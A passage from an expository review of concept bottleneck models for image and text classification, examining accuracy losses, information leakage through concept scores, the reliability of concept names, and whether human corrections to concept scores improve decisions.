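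The average loss of 3.94 points after adaptation is typical of concept models trained on the target dataset. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained three earlier models on 12 datasets and found average losses of 2.6 to 4.9 points compared with a linear classifier on CLIP, though with a smaller image encoder. Newer encoders seem to reduce the loss, which averaged between 0.6 and 1.1 points when Shi and colleagues adapted MM-CBM to four other encoders. The loss was largest on birds with three of these encoders and tied for largest with the fourth. Shi and colleagues give no transfer results for these encoders, so it is unclear whether the gap on unseen datasets would also shrink.

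Retrieval accuracy also fell, mainly in searches for captions. Shi and colleagues used two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MSCOCO, and measured how often a correct match was among the first one, five or ten results. Averaged over these measures, MM-CBM scored 2.48 points below CLIP when it searched for the image that fits a caption and 9.22 points below when it searched for the caption that fits an image. The losses were larger when only the first result counted. The first caption returned was correct for 71.7% of the Flickr30k images, against 85.3% with CLIP, and for 41.9% of the MSCOCO images, against 56.3%.

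Both searches use the same image-text scores, so the difference must come from what is being ranked. A likely reason is that some captions score fairly high with many images. This does no harm when images are ranked for a fixed caption, but it pushes wrong captions up when captions are ranked for a fixed image. Classification also ranks texts for a fixed image, and its average loss in the transfer test is similar to the loss in caption search.

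### What 15,000 common phrases can't express

The losses grow as the classes become more alike. A general vocabulary easily separates a lorry from a frog, as CIFAR-10 requires, but it is less able to separate two breeds of terrier or two species of sparrow, because most of the common words that describe one also describe the other.

Shi and colleagues write that the gap on birds "may partly reflect" bird attributes missing from the vocabulary. SpLiCE, which uses the same vocabulary, had a similar weakness on ImageNet's animal species.

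The two-word limit can also lose information about which part of a bird has which colour. Ozdemir and colleagues show that EZPC, which uses longer phrases, has "a red crest on the head" among its main concepts for the cardinal. A list of short phrases can contain "red", "crest" and "head", but separate scores for them don't record which part is red. A bird with a red head and black wings and a bird with a black head and red wings both fit "red", "black", "head" and "wings". If the scores measure only the named concepts, the model can't tell the two birds apart.

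Shortening the concept list shows how much bird recognition depends on having the right concepts. Shi and colleagues adapted MM-CBM to ImageNet and CUB again, keeping only the concepts the text layer had scored highest on average across the class names. On ImageNet, cutting the list from 4,751 concepts to 2,000 lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 80.4%. On CUB, cutting it from 370 to 200 lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 60.2%, even though this kept a larger share of the list. With only 50 concepts, accuracy on CUB was 38.6% using the highest-scoring concepts and 10.9% using randomly chosen ones.

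Part of this difference comes from the training labels. The 50 selected concepts gave at least one positive label to 44.8% of the bird images, compared with 22.6% for the random list. With 200 or 300 concepts, the random lists covered more images than the selected ones and gave higher accuracy. A concept therefore has to be both relevant to the classes and visible in enough training images.

A general list isn't worse for every task, and common words seem to be enough for common objects. On CIFAR-100 and the textures, the gap between MM-CBM with the general list and zero-shot CLIP was smaller than the gap between the adapted version and the trained classifier. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, SpLiCE's accuracy fell markedly when Bhalla and colleagues replaced their general list with one that a language model had written.

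Writing a new list for each dataset also has a drawback, because the list can change from one run to the next. Shi and colleagues ran their procedure for CIFAR-100 five times and compared the lists in pairs, treating near-synonyms as the same concept. On average, two lists shared 48% of their combined concepts. A developer who writes a list for a narrow field may therefore miss an important concept on one run and get it on the next.

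### What an object detector can't label

A better concept list would solve only part of the problem, because the image layer also needs informative labels to learn each concept. OWLv2 was built to find objects, and Shi and colleagues tested how well it labels activities, interactions and other relations.

GPT-4o turned captions of photographs into 236 pairs of phrases. In each pair, one phrase was true of the photograph and the other mentioned the same things but described a different action or state, as in "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". OWLv2 and GPT-4o then judged both phrases from the image alone.

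| | GPT-4o | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| True phrases accepted | 89.4% | 99.6% |
| False phrases accepted | 19.5% | 97.0% |
| True phrase ranked above the false one, all pairs | 82.6% | 53.8% |
| Same, activities and events | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| Same, social and group relations | 85.7% | 57.1% |

OWLv2 accepted nearly every phrase as long as the objects were there. Its ranking was little better than tossing a coin, which would put the true phrase first half the time. GPT-4o did much better, although it had an advantage because it had also written the phrases. (It did not see the captions when it judged the images.)

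Abstract searches show a similar weakness. For the query "Break a leg!", the text layer captured the theatrical meaning. Its strongest concept was "theater production", and "dress rehearsal" also scored highly. But the image layer responded to concrete things, and in the image that MM-CBM retrieved, the two concepts that contributed most to the match were "bones" and "car crash". Shi and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the detector-based labels. Some abstract queries worked, such as "Hit the sack", which retrieved an image with a toddler bed. The text layer's main concepts for that query were "nap" and "sleeping".

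### What this suggests for social concepts

Shi and colleagues did not test social judgements beyond this small set of phrases, so the following is an inference. Many social concepts describe relations between people. The same four participants and the same table are present whether one person is comforting another or interrupting her. "Passive" is harder still to detect, because it refers partly to what someone doesn't do. A visual CBM for meetings trained on an object detector's labels would probably score such concepts more by who and what is in the room than by how people treat each other.

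A second problem is that a fixed, general vocabulary would probably work best for obvious moods and worst for distinctions that matter only in one kind of meeting, much as it works for objects but not for bird species. Words such as "sad" may be common in image captions, but "Missed Session Question", one of the meeting robot's concepts, is unlikely to be.

The meeting robot partly avoids both problems, because experts wrote its concept list for these meetings and GPT-4 scores the concepts from a transcript. GPT-4o's result on social relations gives only weak support for using a language model in this role. The two models scored 85.7% and 57.1% in that category, which match six sevenths and four sevenths, so the category may have contained as few as seven pairs. The test also used still photographs, while passivity and support develop over time.

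### Why did EZPC lose less?

In the zero-shot tests of EZPC, Z-CBM and MM-CBM, the concept models receive no correct class labels from the target dataset. They differ in the images used for training and in what the concept layer learns to reproduce. The last column gives the difference from zero-shot CLIP in percentage points.

| Test | Training images | What the layer learns from | Difference from CLIP |
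|---|---|---|---|
| EZPC, main test | target dataset, 80% of its classes | CLIP's predictions and the concept phrases | about −1 on four datasets, −5 on ImageNet-1k |
| EZPC, trained on ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 only | CLIP's predictions and the concept phrases | −1.0 on birds, −2.4 on CIFAR-100 |
| Z-CBM, its own tests | none | no training | +0.6 on average |
| MM-CBM, transfer | CC12M | concept labels and matching captions | −9.8 on average |
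| MM-CBM, trained on CLIP's predictions | target dataset | concept labels and CLIP's predictions | −5.1 on average |

EZPC has access to the target dataset in its main test, which explains part of the gap. MM-CBM has to apply what it learned from web captions to pictures that may look quite different.

For the last row of the table, Shi and colleagues trained MM-CBM to imitate CLIP's predictions on unlabelled images from the target dataset. It scored 61.7% on the birds, against CLIP's 62.3%, and 74.7% on ImageNet, against 75.3%. The design with two concept layers can therefore keep nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on birds. But the experiment doesn't show which change closed the gap. The training images and training signal both differed from those in the transfer test, and the concept list probably did too, because Shi and colleagues wrote separate lists for the other models they trained on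 target datasets.

The textures were an exception. The version that imitated CLIP reached only 34.7% on them, well below CLIP's 55.3% and the 50.2% reached in the transfer test. Shi and colleagues suggest that CLIP's predictions on textures are too poor to learn from. This can't be the full explanation, because CLIP is only seven points more accurate on the birds, where the imitation worked. Without the textures, the average loss in this experiment is 2.6 points.

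Access to target images also can't explain the whole difference between the methods. When Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on ImageNet-100 alone, it still lost only one point on the birds. ImageNet-100 contains some birds, but the training signal is probably the more important difference. EZPC's matrix learns to preserve CLIP's ranking of the classes, and its thousands of columns have room for information that no concept phrase describes. Z-CBM similarly approximates CLIP's image embedding, using a vocabulary of millions of phrases. MM-CBM's layers learn mainly to reproduce the labels of a detector and a sentence-similarity model, so they can lose anything in CLIP's embedding that training on these labels and the captions doesn't reward.

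To separate the causes, a developer could retrain MM-CBM on CC12M, changing one thing at a time: first add the 370 bird concepts to the list, then replace the detector's labels with a vision-language model's, and finally train MM-CBM to imitate CLIP's predictions as well. If the first change recovered most of the 26 points, the vocabulary would be the main cause. If only the last change did, much of CLIP's accuracy on birds would depend on information that the named concepts don't capture.

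## Does preserved accuracy show that the concepts mean what their names say?

Accuracy alone can't show that the concepts mean what their names say, because the concept scores can also carry information that no concept describes into the decision. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) defines this leakage as input information that the scores encode beyond their intended meaning. Suppose a scorer usually gives "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.94 for ravens. A person would read both scores as "yes", but a decision layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

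Their results on bird photographs are consistent with this. Two jointly trained CBMs both got 95.6% of the concepts right. The one that passed only yes-or-no values to its decision layer named the right species in 65.0% of cases, compared with 70.8% for the one that passed probabilities. Concept accuracy can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both models. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a score of 0.6 also indicates uncertainty about the concept.

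### Why the names don't affect EZPC's scores

EZPC computes a class score as v A Aᵀ tᵀ, where v and t are the embeddings of the image and the class name and A is the concept matrix. The names of A's columns don't appear in this score, and the columns affect it only through the product A Aᵀ. If Q is a rotation, then (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = A Q Qᵀ Aᵀ = A Aᵀ, because Qᵀ reverses Q. Replacing A with AQ therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, although each new column is a mixture of the old ones.

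Here is a made-up example with two concepts and a rotation of 45 degrees:

| | Image | Class name | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feathers, before | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| long legs, before | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| has feathers, after | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| long legs, after | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The class score is 0.96 both times. Before the rotation, the two concepts contribute equally. Afterwards, "has feathers" appears to explain the whole decision.

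A matrix A whose columns are meaningless can reproduce CLIP's scores if A Aᵀ is the identity matrix, which only requires the rows of A to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. EZPC's matrix for ImageNet has far more columns than rows, so infinitely many matrices of that size meet this condition.

Even random columns approximately preserve CLIP's scores. If A has m random columns of length 1 and the embedding has d dimensions, then (d/m) A Aᵀ equals the identity on average, and the resulting scores typically differ from CLIP's by about 1/√m, or 0.015 for 4,751 columns. The error in the gap between two classes' scores is smaller when their names have similar embeddings, and is about 0.011 when the names have a cosine similarity of 0.7. If CLIP's similarities are 0.28 for "heron" and 0.25 for "crane", random columns would still rank "heron" above "crane" more than 99% of the time,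 but they would reverse a gap of 0.01 almost one time in five. An untrained random matrix would therefore lose some accuracy on a dataset with many similar classes. Training could recover that accuracy without giving the columns any meaning.

EZPC's columns may still be meaningful, because its matching loss keeps them near the concept phrases, though how closely depends on λ. But Ozdemir and colleagues also reached CLIP's accuracy without that loss, so evidence that the columns mean what their names say has to come from something other than accuracy.

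### Random words as concepts

Trained decision layers have a similar weakness. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, consider a linear classifier that works directly on an embedding of d numbers, with weights w. They replace the embedding with k random concept scores and ask how well a new decision layer can reproduce the classifier. They prove that the expected squared error is at most

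λmax × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

Here λmax is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. On average, k random directions capture a fraction k/d of that squared length and lose the rest. Once k reaches d, the decision layer can undo the random mixing completely.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already seen this effect in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. Using a version of CLIP with 512-number embeddings, they compared bird descriptions from GPT-3 with random phrases of one to five English words. With 512 concepts, the random phrases distinguished the 200 species in CUB as well as GPT-3's descriptions did. Halving the number of concepts did little harm, but with 64 the accuracy of the random phrases dropped sharply.

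Random phrases don't need perpendicular embeddings to work, because a trained decision layer can undo any mixing as long as the phrases' embeddings together cover all the dimensions. Yan and colleagues suspect that random phrases work because their embeddings are nearly perpendicular, but this is doubtful. Ozdemir and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between their concept phrases, although they used a different version of CLIP.

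Another of their comparisons points to leakage. Decision layers trained on people's labels for CUB's 312 attributes reached 47.4% accuracy, while those trained on CLIP's similarity scores for the same attributes reached 52.6%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human labels. However, in *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) measured how well two larger versions of CLIP detect these attributes and found AUCs of only 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores that barely track the attributes therefore seem able to identify the birds better than human labels do, and leakage explains this more easily than better concepts would.

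A fair comparison has to limit how many concepts a decision can use. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) for this purpose. It is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. At an NEC of 5, random concepts help little. With five random scores and embeddings of 512 numbers, the error bound is still 99% of its maximum.

The paper's own model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from labels that Grounding DINO produces. At an NEC of 5, it beat earlier CBMs on all five datasets, by 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points. Its lead in accuracy averaged over several NEC values was smaller, at 0.45 to 29.78 points. One would expect a smaller lead if concept quality matters less when a decision can use more concepts.

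A low NEC limits how many concepts a decision uses, but the concept scores can still be wrong. Training can select the five columns out of thousands that best separate a class, whether or not they fit their names. EZPC's published accuracies aren't comparable with figures at an NEC of 5, because hundreds of concepts contribute to each of its class scores.

### High accuracy with the wrong concepts

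Panousis and Marcos measured how often the concepts a model uses for a decision are present in the image. They used CUB and SUN, a dataset of scenes with 102 attributes, because people have labelled the attributes of each image in both. Their models get concept scores either from CLIP's similarities or from a predictor trained on the human labels. A gate then switches concepts on or off for each image. The gate learns only from class labels, so its training doesn't favour attributes that are present over absent ones that help predict the class.

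Their metric, Clarity, is the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision (the share of active concepts that are really present) and the share of concepts switched off. The next table shows results for the larger of their two CLIP versions with two kinds of gate, at the settings that gave the highest Clarity. The numbers of active concepts are calculated from the reported shares.

| Dataset | Gate | Concept scores | Accuracy | Active concepts per image | Precision |
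|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ℓ0 | CLIP | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% |
| CUB | ℓ0 | trained predictor | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% |
| CUB | Bernoulli | CLIP | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% |
| CUB | Bernoulli | trained predictor | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% |
| SUN | ℓ0 | CLIP | 65.1% | 45 | 10.4% |
| SUN | ℓ0 | trained predictor | 59.7% | 20 | 27.0% |
| SUN | Bernoulli | CLIP | 62.0% | 29 | 13.1% |
| SUN | Bernoulli | trained predictor | 56.4% | 13 | 34.5% |

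The most accurate bird model based its decisions on about 51 attributes per photograph, of which about eight were present. Two sample photographs in the paper have 28 and 30 true attributes out of 312, so choosing attributes at random would give a precision of about 9%. Most of what this model's explanation told a user about the bird would be false, even though the model identified the species correctly five times out of six.

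In three of the four comparisons, using CLIP's scores raised accuracy by three to six points and cut precision by more than half. But on the bird data with the Bernoulli gate, the trained predictor was slightly more accurate and about three times as precise. Correct concepts therefore don't always reduce accuracy, but the predictor needed human attribute labels, which CLIP-based models are meant to make unnecessary.

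The usual measure of concept quality hides these differences because it counts every correct "yes" and "no", and most attributes are absent from most pictures. A model that answered "no" for all 312 attributes would be right about 90% of the time.

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts alone whether a model had classified a picture correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and precision (0.94), but the correlation with accuracy was −0.47 and not statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that only eight models were compared, so the small advantage of Clarity over precision means little. People seem to notice when the concepts make no sense, and they don't trust more accurate models more.

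### What a few hundred human labels can repair

In their earlier comparison, Debole and colleagues found that concepts can be much worse in CBMs that get them from foundation models than in CBMs trained on experts' labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such models with a small number of human labels.

The VH-CBM method starts with 40 training images that people have fully labelled. People then label concepts in 60 more images in each of five rounds, for a total of 340 images. For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates a new image's score from labelled images with nearby embeddings. It also estimates the uncertainty of each score, which helps to choose the concepts to label next. A linear decision layer then learns from the estimated scores.

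The tests used images of synthetic 3D shapes (Shapes3d), celebrity faces (CelebA), skin lesions (Derma) and birds (CUB). Each cell in the table gives the average F1 for the concepts, then the F1 for the final decision.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, all human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
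| Label-free CBM | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.67 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.60 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.80 |

The label-free CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP's similarities, identified birds almost as well as the CBM trained on all the human labels, but its concept scores had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. VLG-CBM had far better bird concepts but a lower F1 for the species, so a developer who chose between these two models by accuracy would pick the one with the worse concepts.

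VH-CBM predicted concepts better than the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM on all four datasets. Its scores were also better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often a concept was present. But VH-CBM may also benefit from leakage, with its scores carrying useful information beyond whether a concept is present. On the bird dataset, the CLIP version predicted concepts slightly less accurately than the fully supervised CBM, but its species F1 was 11 points higher.

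The labelling takes less work than before, but it is not trivial. Labelling all 112 bird attributes in 340 images would require about 38,000 answers. For the meeting robot, 340 segments would be two thirds of the whole dataset, which is small enough that people could label every concept at least once to find out how good GPT-4's scores are.

### Giving a model its own answers

Real datasets make leakage hard to isolate because their concept labels contain errors and gaps. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used CUB, whose attribute labels are noisy and sometimes missing. They therefore built artificial tasks where they know every concept and the rule connecting the concepts to the answer.

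In one task, a model classifies pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". The 7,680 robots differ in nine body features, such as the shape of the head or feet. An ordinary image network reached 88% accuracy, a CBM trained on the true labels for the relevant concepts reached 84.5%, and a label-free CBM with 12 concepts labelled by CLIP reached 71.9%.

To look for leakage, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded a model's own concept scores to yes or no and gave them back to the decision layer. For example, a score of 0.62 for "pointy feet" becomes "yes". A person would read the concepts the same way after rounding, so a large loss of accuracy suggests that the decision relied on the exact scores. In the models with automatically chosen or labelled concepts, rounding reduced accuracy about as much as entering the true concept values did. Entering the true values lowered the accuracy of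 the label-free CBM with CLIP's labels by about 15 points on average.

Rounding can also do harm without leakage, because it removes legitimate uncertainty and gives the decision layer values it hasn't seen in training. The models trained on correct concept labels gained more from true values than from their own rounded answers, as they should if the decision layer uses the concepts for their stated meaning.

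The robot task also shows that leaked information can be hard to use. Training covered six of ten kinds of foot, and the concept list had no entry for the other four. One model, a concept embedding model, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. A small classifier trained on these numbers for robots with the unlisted feet could tell whether the feet were pointy or flat with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, so a decision layer trained on familiar robots couldn't reliably use the information, even though it was present.

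A second task, checking Sudoku boards, shows why high average concept accuracy can be misleading. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If a scorer makes independent errors on 1% of these concepts, 24% of boards have at least one scoring error, and at 3% the share is 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar rise, from a quarter of boards to more than half, when they lowered the image resolution and each scorer became only a few percentage points less accurate.

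### How well do foundation models recognise social concepts?

Observers can settle whether a bird has a red crest more easily than whether a person is passive. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, tested foundation models on social judgements such as passivity. Their 403 videos show people talking to Jibo, a small tabletop robot that acted as an empathic companion or as a wellbeing coach in homes and student dormitories.

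Three trained research assistants marked moments when the robot, Jibo, behaved well or made a social error. In one error, Jibo carried on with a face-recognition exercise after the user had left the room. The assistants also recorded which of seven social attributes were involved: emotion, engagement, the mechanics of conversation, what each side knows, the user's intention, relationships, and norms. Where annotations overlapped, the assistants agreed in 91.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76.

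Lee and colleagues then gave transcripts of the marked segments, in most cases with images or video, to 18 model configurations. People did the same tasks for comparison.

| Task | Best model score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social error, good behaviour or neither (accuracy) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Social error or not (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Which attributes are involved (macro F1) | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
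| At least one attribute correct | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Reason for the error, five options (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Better action, five options (accuracy) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The models were almost as good as people at choosing a reason or a better action from a list, but they were poor at noticing errors. The high score for finding at least one correct attribute is less informative, because a model that named all seven would always succeed. GPT-4o, which achieved this score, named exactly the right set in only 4% of cases. The task is also hard for people, who named the right set in 24% of cases.

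Worked examples raised GPT-4o's macro F1 on the attributes from 0.21 to 0.45, probably because they showed the model how the annotators use the categories. However, they lowered its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.40 on the question of whether there was an error. Without examples, adding images to the transcript raised its attribute score only from 0.20 to 0.21.

Google has since released several successors to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the test, and these may do better. The test's tasks also concern a robot's behaviour towards one person, while GPT-4 in the meeting study scores what several people say to each other. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about scores such as "Passive" and "Sad", but they are a good reason to check those scores before trusting them.

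Poor concept scores, as well as overlapping concepts, could explain some of the meeting robot's odd weights. GPT-4's score for "Passive" may partly measure something else, such as whether one person spent the minute telling a long story that nobody needed to interrupt. The regression's weight would then be sensible for what the score measures, but the name would mislead the facilitator.

### Checks before trusting the names

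The most direct check is to compare the scores with human ratings. For the meeting robot, two people could independently rate a random sample of minutes on every concept without seeing GPT-4's scores. Their agreement with each other indicates how well defined each concept is, and so how closely a developer can expect GPT-4 to agree with them.

Percentage agreement is misleading for rare concepts. Suppose GPT-4 and a rater each mark 10 of 100 minutes as sad but agree on only four of them. They also agree on the 84 minutes that neither marked, so their agreement is 88%. If each had marked 10 minutes at random, they would be expected to agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, here (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is low.

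Shuffling the concept names after training never changes accuracy in any of these models, because the names aren't part of the calculation. The developer should instead compare each score with the human labels for every concept. The score for "Sad" should match the labels for "Sad" better than those for "Afraid" or "Passive". For EZPC, the developer could show people explanations with the real names and with shuffled ones, without saying which is which. If people can't tell them apart, the names add nothing to the explanations.

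If the scorer reads the concept's name or description, as GPT-4 and Llama do, the developer can also replace the whole list with irrelevant questions, such as whether the text mentions a colour, and retrain the decision layer. If accuracy stays high, it doesn't depend on the intended concepts. Testing irrelevant adjectives would show whether any sufficiently long list works for the hate-speech classifier of Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues. The classifier lost little accuracy when they replaced the experts' adjectives with GPT-4o's, but that may mean only that both lists cover similar concepts.

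The irrelevant list should have the same number of concepts, and the developer should compare both lists at a small number of effective concepts (NEC) as well as at full length. If a model needs hundreds of concepts to reach its published accuracy and loses most of that accuracy at an NEC of 5 or 10, the explanations it gives users leave out most of what it uses.

Removing a single concept tests different things depending on whether the developer then retrains the decision layer. Without retraining, a change in the predictions shows that the model used the concept's score, but not that the score matches its name. With retraining, unchanged accuracy shows that the other scores contain the same information. If the remaining scores still predict the human labels for sadness almost perfectly after "Sad" is removed, either sadness overlaps heavily with the other concepts or their scores leak,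 meaning they carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

Changing the input is a stronger test. A developer could delete the one sad remark from a transcript and change nothing else. The score for "Sad" should then fall, while the score for "Missed Session Question" should stay the same. Panousis and Marcos suggest a similar test for images, in which a generative model alters or removes a visual feature and the developer checks whether the concept score changes.

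### If the predictions are good, does leakage matter?

A leaky model can still predict well, and the leaked information may even compensate for gaps in the concept list. That is enough for some uses. If a company sorts millions of photographs automatically and nobody reads the concepts, it only needs accuracy on new photographs. But such a company has little reason to use a CBM, since an ordinary classifier would do the same job without a concept list.

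Leakage also isn't always necessary for accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues trained CBMs to maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β × I(X;C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, X is the input, Z is the network's internal representation, C stands for the concepts and Y is the answer. The last term penalises concept scores for revealing more about the input, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the accuracy of the jointly trained CBM that passes on probabilities rose from 70.8% to about 72.7% on the birds and from 79.7% to at least 85.0% on aPY, another dataset of labelled images. On animal photographs, some models became slightly less accurate and others slightly more. Galliamov and colleagues also report much lower leakage.

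Leakage makes the concepts unreliable for uses that depend on their meaning. A facilitator who reads that a participant is "passive" can't use that score to judge the advice if it reflects something else. Correcting the score by hand can then make the decision worse, as it did for the fictional robots. Researchers also can't treat the weights as evidence of what experts pay attention to, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret the weights in their regression.

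An audit for discrimination would also be unreliable, because a model could use gender even if it were left off the concept list. On the celebrity faces, the label-free CBM predicted gender with an F1 of 0.99 from attributes such as hair colour and make-up, although its F1 for those attributes was only 0.58. Some attributes are legitimate clues to gender, but scores this inaccurate probably also contain information about gender taken directly from CLIP's embedding. A decision layer trained for another purpose, such as choosing job applicants, could use the same information.

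## Can people correct the concepts in real time, and does it help?

People can correct a CBM's concept scores while it is running, but there is little evidence that this leads to better decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), doctors and blackjack players corrected the scores. The scores usually became more accurate, but the model's decisions became worse in two of three settings. Simulated corrections have produced larger gains, but in several simulations the corrections revealed the right answer.

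### What one edit does to a decision

In a linear decision layer, changing the score of concept j by d changes the logit by w_j × d, where w_j is the concept's weight, whatever the other scores are. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.75, which is a logit of 1.10, and one of its concepts has a weight of 0.3. Lowering that concept's score from 5 to 0 changes the logit by 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5. The new logit is −0.40, which is a probability of 0.40, so the prediction changes from "yes" to "no" if the cut-off is 50%.

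If the model had started at 0.95, the same edit would have lowered the probability only to 0.81, and the answer would still be "yes", because an edit reverses a decision only when it moves the logit past zero.

Other decision layers are less predictable. In the hate-speech classifier SCBM, the score of one adjective also affects how much the other adjectives count. In EZPC, hundreds of concepts contribute to each class score, so correcting one will rarely change the answer.

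Even in the linear case, the formula guarantees only that an edit has the effect its weight implies. If the weight's sign isn't what the user expects, an accurate correction moves the decision in the opposite direction from the one she expects.

### The meeting robot's two repaired errors

Zhao and colleagues claim that a facilitator can correct the robot's reasoning in real time. To test this, they picked test segments that the CBM had misjudged and looked for the concept that GPT-4 had scored wrongly. They replaced that score with what they took to be the right value and reran the logistic regression. They report two examples.

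In one case, a participant felt stuck but named specific barriers and showed motivation to change. GPT-4 scored this as resistance, giving "Deny Changes" a 5, and the CBM recommended a facilitator intervention. Lowering the score to 0 changed the CBM's answer to "no", which matched the expert's marking.

In the other example, participants gave brief, standard answers during a round of introductions. GPT-4 scored them 5 on "Passive", and the CBM predicted that no intervention was needed. Lowering the score to 0 changed the prediction to "yes". The expert had also wanted an intervention, because introductions are a good moment to encourage people to say more.

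Zhao and colleagues write that this correction lets the model recognise a "procedural nuance" about introductions. But it worked only because "Passive" has a negative weight, which applies throughout every meeting. If GPT-4 misses that a participant has gone silent and the leader correctly raises "Passive" from 0 to 5, the robot becomes less likely to suggest drawing that person out.

Two successes are weak evidence of how often correction works. Zhao and colleagues give no success rate, and because they edited only wrong decisions, they couldn't test whether corrections also make right decisions wrong. This risk matters because a good model makes far more right decisions than wrong ones. Suppose the CBM misjudged 80 of the 517 segments. If corrections fixed half of these errors but reversed one in ten of the 437 right decisions, they would remove 40 errors and add about 44.

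The researchers also knew the desired answer when they looked for the faulty score. Many social scores are debatable, so someone who knows the right answer may well find a score they can change to produce it. A leader in a meeting wouldn't know the right answer. A fairer test would ask people who haven't seen the expert's markings to correct the scores in a random sample of segments, then count how many decisions the corrections fixed and how many they broke.

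### Simulated corrections that give away the answer

Shi and colleagues tested corrections to MM-CBM on all the test images of ImageNet and CUB and counted the decisions that the corrections broke. For each image, they raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present by a fixed amount, then had the model classify the image again. At full strength, this amount was the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept scores.

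| Change to the concept scores | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Raise labelled concepts, half strength | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Raise labelled concepts, full strength | 84.69% | 77.22% |
| Raise labelled concepts, double strength | 77.26% | 71.74% |
| Half strength, shuffled labels | 81.08% | 53.54% |
| Set all other concepts to zero | 50.73% | 52.50% |
| Replace all scores with the yes-or-no labels | 49.41% | 58.64% |

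At half strength, the correction fixed 41.1% of the errors on ImageNet and broke 2.7% of the correct decisions, for a net gain of 2,660 images out of 50,000. On the bird dataset, it fixed 60.7% and broke 9.9%, for a net gain of 388 images. Stronger corrections broke many more correct decisions, and at double strength they caused more errors than they fixed on both datasets.

Replacing every score with "yes" or "no" was much worse than making no correction. Shi and colleagues point out that this discards the strength of each score and treats every concept that the object detector missed as absent. A person who pushes a slider to 0 or 1 makes a similar but less extreme edit, since it changes only one concept.

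The gains at half strength may overstate how much a person's corrections would help, because the labels used as corrections probably depend on each image's true class. In training, the object detector searched each image only for the concepts listed for its true class, and Shi and colleagues don't describe a different procedure for the test images. If they used the same one, a photograph of a heron can receive a correction for "long neck" only because that phrase is on the list for herons. A concept that is visible in the photograph but appears only on the list for cranes gets no correction. The corrected scores would then carry information about the right class that a person looking at the photograph wouldn't have.

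Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests how much this information improves accuracy. They removed all concepts not on the true class's list, without indicating which of the remaining ones were present. This alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, almost as much as the correction did. They describe the removal as a diagnostic and warn against treating it as a way to use the model.

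However, the benefit of the class list depends on training. The main version of MM-CBM was trained to give low scores to concepts outside the true class's list. In a version that ignored those concepts during training, the same removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.44% to 80.86%. The correction experiment appears to have used the main version, in which the list helps.

In their shuffled control, Shi and colleagues kept the number of corrections per image but assigned them to the wrong concepts, and the gain disappeared. They conclude that the benefit depends on what the concepts mean. But shuffling also breaks the link between the corrections and the true class, so the gain would be expected to disappear even if corrections helped only by revealing that class. A better control would search each test image for the concepts of several plausible classes, such as the model's five most likely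 answers, or have people label the images without knowing the class.

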